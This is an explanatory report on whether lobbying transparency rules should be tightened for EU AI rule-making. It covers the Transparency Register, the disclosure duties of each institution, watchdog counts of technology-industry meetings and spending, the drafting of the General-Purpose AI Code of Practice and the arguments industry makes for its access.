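# Should lobbying transparency rules be tightened for EU AI rule-making?

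## How the EU makes AI rules and what lobbyists must disclose

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for companies and public bodies according to the risk of the system or model they build or use. Technology companies, trade associations, campaign groups and universities lobbied the EU institutions during the drafting of the law, and they still do as officials settle its details. Lobbying is legal, and the EU treaties require the institutions to maintain a dialogue with outside interests. The dispute is over how much of the lobbying the public should see. Campaign groups, chiefly Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and Transparency International EU, argue that large technology companies had unequal and partly hidden access to the people who wrote the rules. They want balanced access to officials and a legally binding lobby register that also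 covers national governments. Companies and their associations answer that lawmakers need their expertise.

The EU relies on the Transparency Register, a public database where organisations that lobby its institutions declare their budgets, staff and interests. It held more than 12,000 entries at the end of 2022. How much outsiders can learn from it depends on whom a lobbyist approaches and at what stage of law-making.

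### The path of an AI rule

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. Its digital department drafted the AI Act after a public consultation on a 2020 white paper, and the Commission published the proposal in April 2021. The public could look up lobby meetings held by commissioners, their private offices (called cabinets) and the directors-general who run departments. The Commission did not have to publish meetings held by the directors and heads of unit below them, who manage much of the drafting.

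Parliament and the Council, where national governments amend and adopt laws, then each prepared a position on the AI Act. In Parliament, a member called the rapporteur drafts the position and leads the work on it, while other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, when only rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. In the Council, diplomats from the permanent representations (the member states' embassies to the EU) amended the text in a working party, and ministers approved the result in December 2022. Those diplomats had almost no disclosure duties.

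The three institutions reconciled their texts in trilogue, a series of closed negotiations that ran from June to December 2023. Negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise wording. The public can read the opening positions and the final deal. ClientEarth, an environmental-law group that campaigns for openness, says in *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025) that the only public source on what happens in between is the lead rapporteur's spoken updates in committee. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, proposed years ago that they publish the four-column table, agendas and a calendar of meetings. ClientEarth says the institutions have carried out only the Ombudsman's proposals on opening positions and final outcomes.

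The Council has defended confidentiality by arguing that governments could not move from a position once it was public. EU judges have rejected this, reasoning that the public understands that a proposal may change. In rulings of 2018 and 2023, they treated trilogue tables and Council working papers as legislative documents that people can request. But the reply to a request can still come after negotiators have reached a deal. On 30 January 2024, ClientEarth asked the Council for the dates and agendas of trilogues on a packaging law, and the Council replied on 13 March, nine days after the deal. Even if the four-column table were published promptly, it would show which institution wanted which words but not who had suggested them. ClientEarth therefore makes an indirect argument about lobbying, that secrecy favours groups with the contacts to obtain drafts informally.

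Much of the technical detail is written after the law is passed. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can meet their duties under the Act. The Commission's AI Office organised the work, and independent experts chaired the drafting groups. CEN and CENELEC, which are private standards bodies, write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and companies can follow these standards to show that they comply with the law. EU disclosure duties apply to politicians and officials of the EU institutions, so they cover a company's meeting with a head of unit in the AI Office but not one with an outside expert who chairs a drafting group. CEN and CENELEC have not signed the agreement behind the register, so nobody has to register to join a standards committee.

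### The register and the 2021 agreement

The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) sets the register's rules and defines lobbying by its purpose. Anyone who tries to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions is an "interest representative", whether they meet officials, answer consultations, run campaigns or commission research. The exceptions include legal advice on compliance, spontaneous meetings, the activities of member states' own authorities, and submissions that answer an institution's "direct and specific requests" for factual information, data or expertise. The last exception matters in a technical field because a model developer's reply to such a request can shape a rule without counting as lobbying. The European Commission applies the same exception in its current rules on commissioners' meetings.

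Every registrant names the EU laws and policies it targets and estimates how many full-time staff work on them. The financial duties vary:

- Companies and trade associations estimate their yearly lobbying costs and name the consultancies they hire, with the cost of each.
- Consultancies and law firms list their clients and the revenue from each.
- Organisations that do not represent commercial interests give their total budget and main sources of funding. They name any contributor who supplies more than 10% of the budget and more than €10,000.

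Companies report costs in brackets, and the top bracket is "€10 million or more", so a company that spends €30 million can look the same as one that spends €10 million.

Under the agreement, Parliament, the Council and the Commission make some kinds of access conditional on registration, a principle called conditionality, and each institution decides which kinds. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by officials who run the register, lists the main ones: meeting a commissioner, obtaining a pass to Parliament's buildings, speaking at a parliamentary hearing and taking certain seats on Commission expert groups. The agreement does not require companies to register, so anyone who doesn't need this access can legally lobby without registering.

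The legal basis limits how "mandatory" the agreement can be. Article 295 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the three institutions make binding arrangements for their own cooperation, but gives them no power over outsiders. According to The Good Lobby, a civil society group, Parliament asked the Commission in 2014 for a legislative proposal, and the Commission offered an interinstitutional agreement instead. A law would have been harder to pass because the treaties have no article written for lobbying, and the general fallback, Article 352, requires every government in the Council to agree.

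A joint secretariat, with the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022, checks applications before activating them, monitors existing entries and investigates complaints. It can remove a lobbyist from the register, ban the lobbyist from returning for 20 working days to two years, and publish the measure. The lobbyist can ask the institutions' secretaries-general to review the ban, and can then go to the Court of Justice or the Ombudsman. The secretariat cannot impose fines. In a 2024 special report on the register, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, contrasted this with systems based on legislation in Germany, which can fine a lobbyist up to €50,000 for an intentional breach, and Ireland, where the law allows up to two years in prison.

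### Who is covered, and since when

Which officials the rules cover depends on their institution and rank. The table combines Navarro and colleagues' account of the rules as they stood in November 2025 with the auditors' findings on MEPs' assistants and the permanent representations.

| Person lobbied | Must the lobbyist be registered? | Must the meeting be published? |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners and cabinets | Yes | Yes, with minutes |
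| Commission managers, down to head of unit | Yes | Yes, with minutes |
| Lower-ranking Commission staff | No, but staff should check | No |
| MEPs and their assistants | No, only recommended | Yes, if scheduled |
| Parliament's managers, down to head of unit | Yes | Yes |
| Council secretariat | Only for the secretary-general and directors-general | No |
| Permanent representations | Only for the top two diplomats, around their country's presidency | Same limits, under a political pledge |
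| National ministries | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |

Parliament widened its disclosure duties first, changing its Rules of Procedure on 13 September 2023. Since 1 November 2023, all MEPs and their assistants have had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. By then, Parliament had already adopted its position on the AI Act, and the trilogue had about five weeks left. Rapporteurs must also annex to their reports a list of those who gave them input. This duty used to cover any "entities or persons", but the European Parliament (2025) reworded it to refer to "interest representatives".

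The European Commission extended its rules on meeting lobbyists after the AI Act had become law. Its *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) is dated 4 December 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *IMPORTANT* (2024), the Transparency Register's notice to lobbyists. Since then, directors and heads of unit may meet only registered lobbyists, and the Commission must publish those meetings with minutes. Bion, in *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*, reported an estimate by the Green MEP Daniel Freund that this added 1,100 people to the 400 already covered. The published record names the organisation, the subject and the official, but it need not name the individual lobbyist. The European Ombudsman has told the Commission to restore the option of asking lobbyists to disclose their names.

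Parliament's managers were the last group required to disclose meetings. The decision published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2025) is dated 5 May 2025, although the secretariat's slides give 10 May. The duty began on 1 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament staff in positions of responsibility must disclose any meetings* (2025). The narrower rules thus applied for nearly all of the negotiations on the AI Act. The wider Commission rules were in force for the last six months of work on the Code of Practice and for the preparation of the Digital Omnibus, the November 2025 package that reopened the Act.

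The Council has made the least progress on transparency. When it joined the register in 2021, member states pledged that during their country's six-month presidency and the six months before it, their permanent representative and deputy would meet only registered lobbyists and would publish those meetings. At any one time, the pledge covers two of the 27 countries, and four diplomats if each country has one deputy. It leaves out the more junior diplomats who negotiate a text like the AI Act line by line. Some governments voluntarily do more. Civil Society Europe's *The Need for Transparency is Clear* (2025) found that a handful of permanent representations publish all the relevant information, while others barely reveal how they are organised or which groups their ambassadors meet.

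Rules for national ministries are just as uneven. Kergueno (2024), in *Briefing*, a survey for Transparency International EU, counted 15 member states with public lobby registers and only five that require officials to publish their contacts with lobbyists. The auditors classified the systems differently and counted eight states with mandatory registration and four with voluntary schemes.

Freedom of information law fills part of the gap. EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives people a right to request documents held by the Commission, the Council and Parliament, which can include lobbyists' emails and notes of meetings. National laws do the same for some governments. Parliament treats an MEP's own papers as Parliament documents only once the MEP has formally tabled them, so the right does not cover them before then. Outsiders therefore depend on what MEPs choose to declare about their lobby meetings.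 Porche (2025), in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, found 88 MEPs who had not declared any meetings in the first year of the current Parliament. Some may have held none, but Porche thinks it more plausible that they did not report them. Among the meetings that MEPs did declare, "exchange of views" was one of the most common descriptions of the subject.

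### The Commission's consultation rules

Besides the disclosure rules on who met whom, the Commission has Better Regulation Guidelines on whom it should consult and what evidence it should gather before it proposes a law. They call for public consultation and, where a proposal will have significant effects, an impact assessment. The guidelines are internal, but the Ombudsman can treat an unjustified departure from them as maladministration.

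On 27 November 2025 the Ombudsman did so over how the Commission had prepared changes to farm policy and to companies' duties on human rights and the environment. Neither case concerned the AI Act. In a final decision of June 2026 the Ombudsman remained unconvinced by the Commission's promises to improve. ClientEarth's *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (2026), a press release from one of the complainants, relays the points that a change in political priorities does not excuse the Commission from its procedures, and that the "implementation dialogues" and "reality checks" that have increasingly replaced ordinary consultations give too much weight to large lobbies.

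The Commission was revising the guidelines at the time, and the new requirements it would have to follow were still undecided. It had committed to publishing a climate consistency assessment with every legislative proposal, but the Ombudsman found its other plans too vague to ensure "transparent, evidence-based and inclusive law-making".

### Accuracy and enforcement

The European Court of Auditors' 2024 audit is the most thorough outside check on the register. The auditors ran data tests on all 12,653 entries and examined 100 of them closely. They found duplicate registrations, missing mandatory data and inconsistent financial figures. They chose the 100 because they looked risky, so the results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for the whole register. A firmer finding, from the full data set, shows that weak disclosure is not confined to companies. Of the 3,529 registrants that called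 themselves NGOs or similar bodies, 1,207 did not have to disclose who funded them because they had declared that they represented their own or their members' interests.

*Lobbying in the EU* (2025), a study by legal scholars at the University of Barcelona, reports that the secretariat checked 4,973 entries in 2020 and found satisfactory data in 43%. It asked for updates to 30% and removed 27%. Only 382 of the checks were random, and most of the checks covered new registrants, whom the secretariat did not then screen before they appeared online. The 2021 agreement introduced screening at entry, and in 2022 the secretariat removed 14% of the registrants it checked, down from an average of 24% in 2019–2021.

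The secretariat rarely removes registrants for misconduct. Between 2019 and 2022 it removed an average of 990 a year, mostly because they had failed a data check or missed an annual update. The auditors found only six removals that followed a complaint and an investigation, and one ban on registering again. The Ombudsman separately found that the secretariat's failure to carry out meaningful investigations was maladministration, according to the auditors' press release, which appears in CDE Almería's *Lobbying lawmakers*. *The Transparency Register*, a commentary by the European consumer organisation BEUC, adds that the Ombudsman wanted the secretariat to verify declarations against independent sources, which would be a heavy task for its staff of ten.

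The auditors recommended that the secretariat check every entry at least once every three years, or about 4,000 a year given the register's size. According to Navarro and colleagues, it checked 4,441 existing entries in 2024 but only just over 1,800 in 2025 up to mid-November, as its checks of new applications rose from 3,536 to more than 6,000. The secretariat had also been criticised for having no rules of procedure, but the Transparency Register's *Documents* page has listed a set since August 2026.

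The auditors also wanted all three institutions to adopt a common definition of a "meeting" and to bar unregistered lobbyists from meeting directors and more senior managers. They suggested doing this, for example, during the review of the agreement due by July 2025. The Commission and Parliament went further through their own decisions, which extended the restriction down to heads of unit. National delegations in the Council saw no reason to reopen the agreement. The Council of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (June 2025) records their view that the register works well and that there is "no need to revise" its legal basis.

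## Why watchdogs want tighter rules

Three groups lead the campaign for tighter rules. Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne research corporate influence and campaign against it, often together. Transparency International EU, part of a worldwide anti-corruption network, accepts lobbying as a normal part of democracy but wants common rules for it.

### Counting the meetings

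The main figures on AI Act lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 during the trilogue. On 12 October 2023 Parltrack, a project that collects data on Parliament's work, scraped the lobby meetings that MEPs had declared and found 51,846, of which 12,924 had taken place in 2023. *Byte by byte* counted a meeting as one about AI if its title or a related field mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. It then used public information to sort the lobbyists into industry, trade associations, civil society, academia and public bodies, and left the category blank where it found no information.

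This produced 277 meetings on AI in 2023. Companies and trade associations held 185 of them, or 67%, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings, while OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. That month, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

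Access to the Commission was more lopsided. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their cabinets.

The method has several gaps:

- A meeting about the AI Act drops out if the MEP described it only as an "exchange of views".
- In 2023 most MEPs did not have to declare meetings, so part of the rise from 56% to 67% could reflect a change in who declared them.
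- The Commission figures leave out directors and heads of unit, who did not yet have to publish their meetings.
- The scrape of MEPs' meetings missed the last eight weeks of the trilogue.
- A start-up counts the same as Google, and a company that wanted strict rules counts the same as one that wanted none.

These gaps make the exact percentages unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the whole imbalance. MEPs declared more than six times as many AI meetings with business as with civil society. For the true numbers to be equal, MEPs would have had to leave out or mislabel civil society meetings far more often than business ones.

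A balanced figure is harder to determine. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, the register holds more than 17,500 organisations, of which about 47% are companies or trade associations and at most 27% are NGOs. Business therefore had a larger share of the AI meetings than of the register. The comparison is rough because the register has grown since 2023 and many of its members have no interest in AI.

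Counts also reveal little about what lobbyists asked for. The public knows what OpenAI and Microsoft sought in some meetings because the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak chose to describe those meetings to Corporate Europe Observatory. She said that OpenAI had given a presentation on what ChatGPT could do and asked for "flexibility", and that members of Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments.

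Transparency International EU's figures cover a later period and all policy areas. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) uses the records that became available when the Commission extended its disclosure rules to managers. They list 5,813 meetings between the start of the new Commission in December 2024 and 8 April 2025, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission. Civil society accounted for 16%. The totals count each organisation separately, so one meeting with five lobby groups counts as five.

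Only 492 of the meetings mentioned digital issues, which included both the AI Act and enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is hard to establish how many were about AI because the Commission had stopped labelling meetings by policy area. Kergueno also cautions that access is not the same as influence on legislation. The firmest result is that earlier studies had missed a large part of the Commission's contact with lobbyists.

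The 16% cannot be compared with older figures because the new records cover many more officials. An analysis by the news outlet Table.Media, reported by The Good Lobby (2026), avoids this problem by looking only at commissioners' cabinets, whose meetings have been public since 2014. In that analysis, NGOs had 16% of cabinet meetings in 2025, down from 22% during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president. Companies had 40% and trade associations 29%. This is better evidence that civil society's share of meetings has fallen, although it too covers meetings on every subject, not just AI.

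### Money and staff

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also add up the lobbying costs that digital companies and their associations declare in the register. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* gives their totals as €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of 56% in four years. The 2025 figure covers 733 registered groups (TechCentral.ie, 2025). The ten largest spenders account for €49 million of it, according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). Meta declared spending in the top bracket, €10 million or more.

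The industry's lobbying staff also grew, from the equivalent of 699 full-time lobbyists in 2023 to 890 in 2025, and 437 of its lobbyists held passes to Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

None of these figures is specific to AI, because the same budgets and staff also cover competition, online platforms, data protection and all other digital policy. Companies do not have to disclose how much they spend lobbying on each law. The two groups found that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). AI's share of the spending may therefore be large, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it.

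Technology's lead over other industries depends on the measure. In the 2026 report, LobbyControl and its partner counted only companies and associations that declared lobbying budgets of at least €1 million. Technology came first with €73 million, not far ahead of finance with €66.75 million. Technology's budget had also grown the most since 2020, by €26.74 million, of which Amazon accounted for €7.25 million.

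The totals depend on the accuracy of the register's data. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the secretariat's investigation led to changes worth €47.7 million. The groups cite this as evidence that a voluntary register does not produce accurate data. But only €2.45 million of the changes were additions. The other €45.3 million came from entries that registrants had overstated or that disappeared from the register, so the raw totals can overstate lobbying as well as understate it. For the 2026 report, the groups removed 16 entries from little-known organisations without Brussels offices because they thought the amounts were implausibly high. Such errors would not explain the growth at Amazon or Meta.

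### Who could speak during the drafting of the Code

The watchdogs' most detailed account of unequal access concerns the Code of Practice. The Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to draft it, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback through plenary sessions and workshops. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, drew on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers.

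The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. It also invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were from the United States, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. Sources told the investigators that these organisations never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

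The other participants could attend plenaries and working group meetings but had few chances to speak. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where participants could vote on each other's questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could not unmute themselves or write comments, though they could react with emojis. Sometimes the deadline for requesting a speaking slot passed before the AI Office had circulated the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

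Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers were indeed a small minority of the organisations involved. But being outnumbered mattered less because few people could speak in the plenaries, while providers could talk to the chairs directly in workshops.

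The Commission denied any favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted by Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with workshops for providers only. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave Corporate Europe Observatory a better defence, saying the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". The AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, and the AI Office included it while also giving providers direct access.

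Farrell's argument could justify separate workshops, because the chairs needed to know what providers could do in practice. It does not explain why the other participants did not receive the minutes. Sharing them would have let everyone respond to the providers' arguments without reducing the providers' access.

As work on the code neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the further charge, in the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired that year, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a think tank. Seeing the text early would have been a larger advantage than a separate workshop, because other participants could not comment on wording they had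 not seen.

### A change between drafts

The April 2025 investigation traced one provision through drafts of the Code. The second draft separated "systemic" risks, which providers of the most advanced models would have to assess and mitigate, from a weaker category of additional risks to consider. It listed large-scale illegal discrimination as systemic. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for it to be moved to the additional risks, and the third draft moved it there. Under that draft, providers would need to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

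Corporate Europe Observatory infers from the shared wording that the two companies coordinated their positions. This seems likely, although both could have copied a trade association's text. The change matches their request, but that does not prove the request caused it. The condition about advanced capabilities resembles the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, so the chairs could have reached the same result on legal grounds, but the public had no record of their reasons.

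The final Code did not put discrimination back on the mandatory list. Its safety chapter requires providers of the most advanced models to always address four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Providers must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised companies that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

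### Complaints to the Ombudsman

The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the drafting. The Commission had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, all three had ties to model providers:

- Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while it was working for the AI Office.
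- Intellera belongs to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities.

Insiders said the consultants organised meetings, handled communications and summarised participants' written comments for the drafters. These tasks did not include writing the Code, but a summary can affect which arguments a drafter notices. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they could still be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

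In May 2025 the groups complained to the European Ombudsman. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms under its own tender conditions, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The complaint has no known outcome. In May 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of them about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One concerned possible gaps between the Code and the AI Act, including on reporting energy use.

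The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* describes a civil society organisation's complaint about harmonised standards for AI. The organisation objected that CEN and CENELEC do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings, and argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. A participant in standards work had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that consultants could join a standards body without revealing their clients. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

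In the newest dispute, Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby objected to the Commission's choice of special envoy for industrial AI, who they say has conflicts of interest through board positions and shares in AI companies. The Ombudsman has opened an inquiry, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. A lobby register would not settle such a case, because it records outsiders who approach officials, not the financial interests of officials and advisers.

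### What the watchdogs demand

The groups agree that the public should know more about lobbying. They differ on how far the EU should restrict it.

| Issue | LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory | Transparency International EU |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Legally binding, with sanctions for inaccurate entries | Mandatory and public, under common standards across the EU |
| Finances | A lobbying budget from every registrant, including NGOs | Funding, spending, staff and clients |
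| Contacts with officials | An end to secret trilogues | Routine publication of officials' contacts with lobbyists |
| Access | No privileged access for industry, and a "firewall" against Big Tech | A balanced choice of whom officials meet |

The first three rows are about disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl want a binding register mainly for enforcement, since the secretariat cannot fine anyone under the present agreement. Their headline demands in 2026 do not mention national governments, but Transparency International EU's proposal does cover them. In the 2024 briefing, Kergueno found that only three member states had registers that covered both government and parliament and required key information, including finances. The briefing calls for harmonised rules across the EU, with an independent authority to enforce a code of conduct. These rules would cover lobbying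 in national capitals, where governments decide what their diplomats will say in the Council.

Publishing records of meetings would not reveal the papers that lobbyists hand over. Transparency International EU's standard allows for a "legislative footprint", a record of who contributed to a law, which could include these papers. For now, Corporate Europe Observatory obtains such papers through freedom of information requests and publishes them. Thousands of people also signed a petition it ran with LobbyControl to open up the trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory's February 2023 study of the AI Act, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, had already made ClientEarth's argument against closed negotiations and added that they favour well-funded lobbyists.

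The demands on access would change whom officials meet. Transparency International EU wants the Commission to hear a wider range of voices but does not propose shutting companies out. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl want the EU to deal with large technology companies as it does with tobacco companies. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. Its guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and to do so openly.

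The case for a firewall rests on the claim that Big Tech's business model conflicts directly with the public interest, as tobacco's does with public health. That is much harder to show for AI, which the EU wants its companies and public services to use more. Unequal meeting counts and the dispute over the Code don't prove it. A firewall would also be hard to combine with a voluntary code that works only if providers agree to sign it. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the tobacco comparison, since the AI Office could have published minutes of the provider workshops whether or not the companies should have been allowed to attend.

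## Why industry defends its access

An official who drafts a rule on testing AI systems may never have built or tested one. Developers know what their tests can detect, how long they take and how much they cost, and do not publish all of this. Officials who never spoke to developers could easily demand a test that nobody can carry out, or overlook one that most developers already run.

Companies also learn where laws overlap, because they must obey all of them at once. DigitalEurope's *Digital omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a large technology association in Brussels, describes problems that industry had raised for years, such as the growing number of separate portals for reporting incidents. An official who manages one law might not notice that a company must report the same failure under several others. Such complaints can be both accurate and self-interested, and officials can check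 them against the laws.

The number of meetings looks less suspicious given how many businesses the AI Act affects. The Act covers AI in medical devices, recruitment and critical infrastructure, and a maker of hospital scanners cannot represent a chatbot developer. This helps to explain why businesses held most of the AI meetings that MEPs declared in 2023, but it explains less well why Google and Microsoft were among the lobbyists with the most meetings.

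The associations also reject the label "Big Tech". In January 2026 the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights*, which compared the Digital Omnibus with lobbyists' demands. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited eight companies and associations to respond, according to its *EU* page on the dispute. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond, but DigitalEurope (2026) did, and called Corporate Europe Observatory "incorrect in its recurring characterisation" of the association as representing only or mainly Big Tech. The objection has some basis, since DigitalEurope's members include national trade associations as well as large companies. But outsiders still cannot tell from a meeting record which members' interests an association put first.

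Large technology companies already register and declare their lobbying costs, and they can defend their meetings with officials without opposing disclosure of those meetings. For example, a company could accept a legally binding register, which would place the same duties on its competitors, but still object to a "firewall" that limited its meetings.

The European Commission says in its defence that it talks to all sides. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had always been open to questions from civil society, and pointed out that it had answered Corporate Europe Observatory's questions about AI standards in writing and met two of the group's representatives a week later. This shows that critics can get a hearing, but not that they have the same chance to shape a text, which was the complaint about the provider workshops for the Code of Practice.

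### Objections to wider rules

A binding register would also reach small organisations that now lobby without registering. Estimating a lobbying budget is a minor task for Google, but it would take time from other work at a charity or start-up with two employees, and a fine for a mistake would hurt them more. Many registrants already fail data checks or miss their annual updates. Lawmakers could exempt organisations that spend little on lobbying, but a threshold would give larger lobbyists a reason to split their work among small entities.

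The Council has traditionally cited confidentiality when objecting to disclosure. EU judges have rejected that argument for legislative documents, and it is weaker still for a list of meetings, because an entry showing that a diplomat met Microsoft about the AI Act does not reveal what the diplomat's government is willing to concede. Companies also have reason to want confidentiality, since they may want to show officials unpublished safety tests or product plans. But a public record can name the company and the subject without including those papers, and EU freedom of information law already protects commercial interests.

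Governments' authority over their own officials is a harder obstacle to overcome. Ministries answer to national parliaments, so an EU law that told a ministry in Lisbon or Warsaw how to record its visitors would face political resistance, and any one government might be able to veto it. This objection is weaker for diplomats at the permanent representations. When they amend an EU law, they help make rules for people in 26 other countries, who have no vote on the government that sent them.

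Campaign groups lobby too, and an official who hears from Corporate Europe Observatory has good reason to ask who funds it. Some of the organisations that represent the public in standards work depend on EU money. The European Commission says it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, received €1.65 million. The grants cover all kinds of standards, of which AI is a small part. A sceptic could still object that the Commission funds some of the groups it then cites as evidence of balance.

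Sceptics of tighter rules can also cite the auditors' finding that about a third of registered NGOs did not have to name their funders. But closing that gap would make the rules stricter, so the argument for equal scrutiny supports wider disclosure. The watchdogs' demands also cover NGOs' finances.

### Who writes the AI standards

The expertise argument is strongest for harmonised standards. The AI Act requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an acceptable level, but doesn't specify how to measure those risks. Standards are meant to turn such duties into procedures and tests. Companies that follow a standard gain a "presumption of conformity" with the parts of the law it covers, but only once the Commission has assessed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

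CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, for this work in 2021. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that translating law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the standards' main users. Progress also depends on the people companies are willing to send. The work fell so far behind that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" in October 2025 to speed it up.

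Some of the committee's questions are political as well as technical, such as how much bias a recruitment system may have. Engineers can measure the system's error rate, but they are not trained to decide how much discrimination society should tolerate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has pointed out that the EU's system of product standards originally kept political decisions with the EU institutions.

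Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, tried to establish who sits on JTC 21. Without a public list to work from, the group searched online, especially on LinkedIn, for people who said they took part. It found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
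| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The group also counted the members of national AI standards committees. In *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Kroet reports corporate shares of 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands.

A sample of people who advertise their role is not random, because consultants have a commercial reason to mention standards work on LinkedIn and civil servants may not. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so CEO had missed at least 57. With a total of exactly 200, companies and consultancies would still have a majority if they employed at least 23 of the missing 57. The Commission acknowledged that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature of standards", but added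 that civil society took part much more than in other work on product safety.

A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account. A task group within JTC 21 had sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered.

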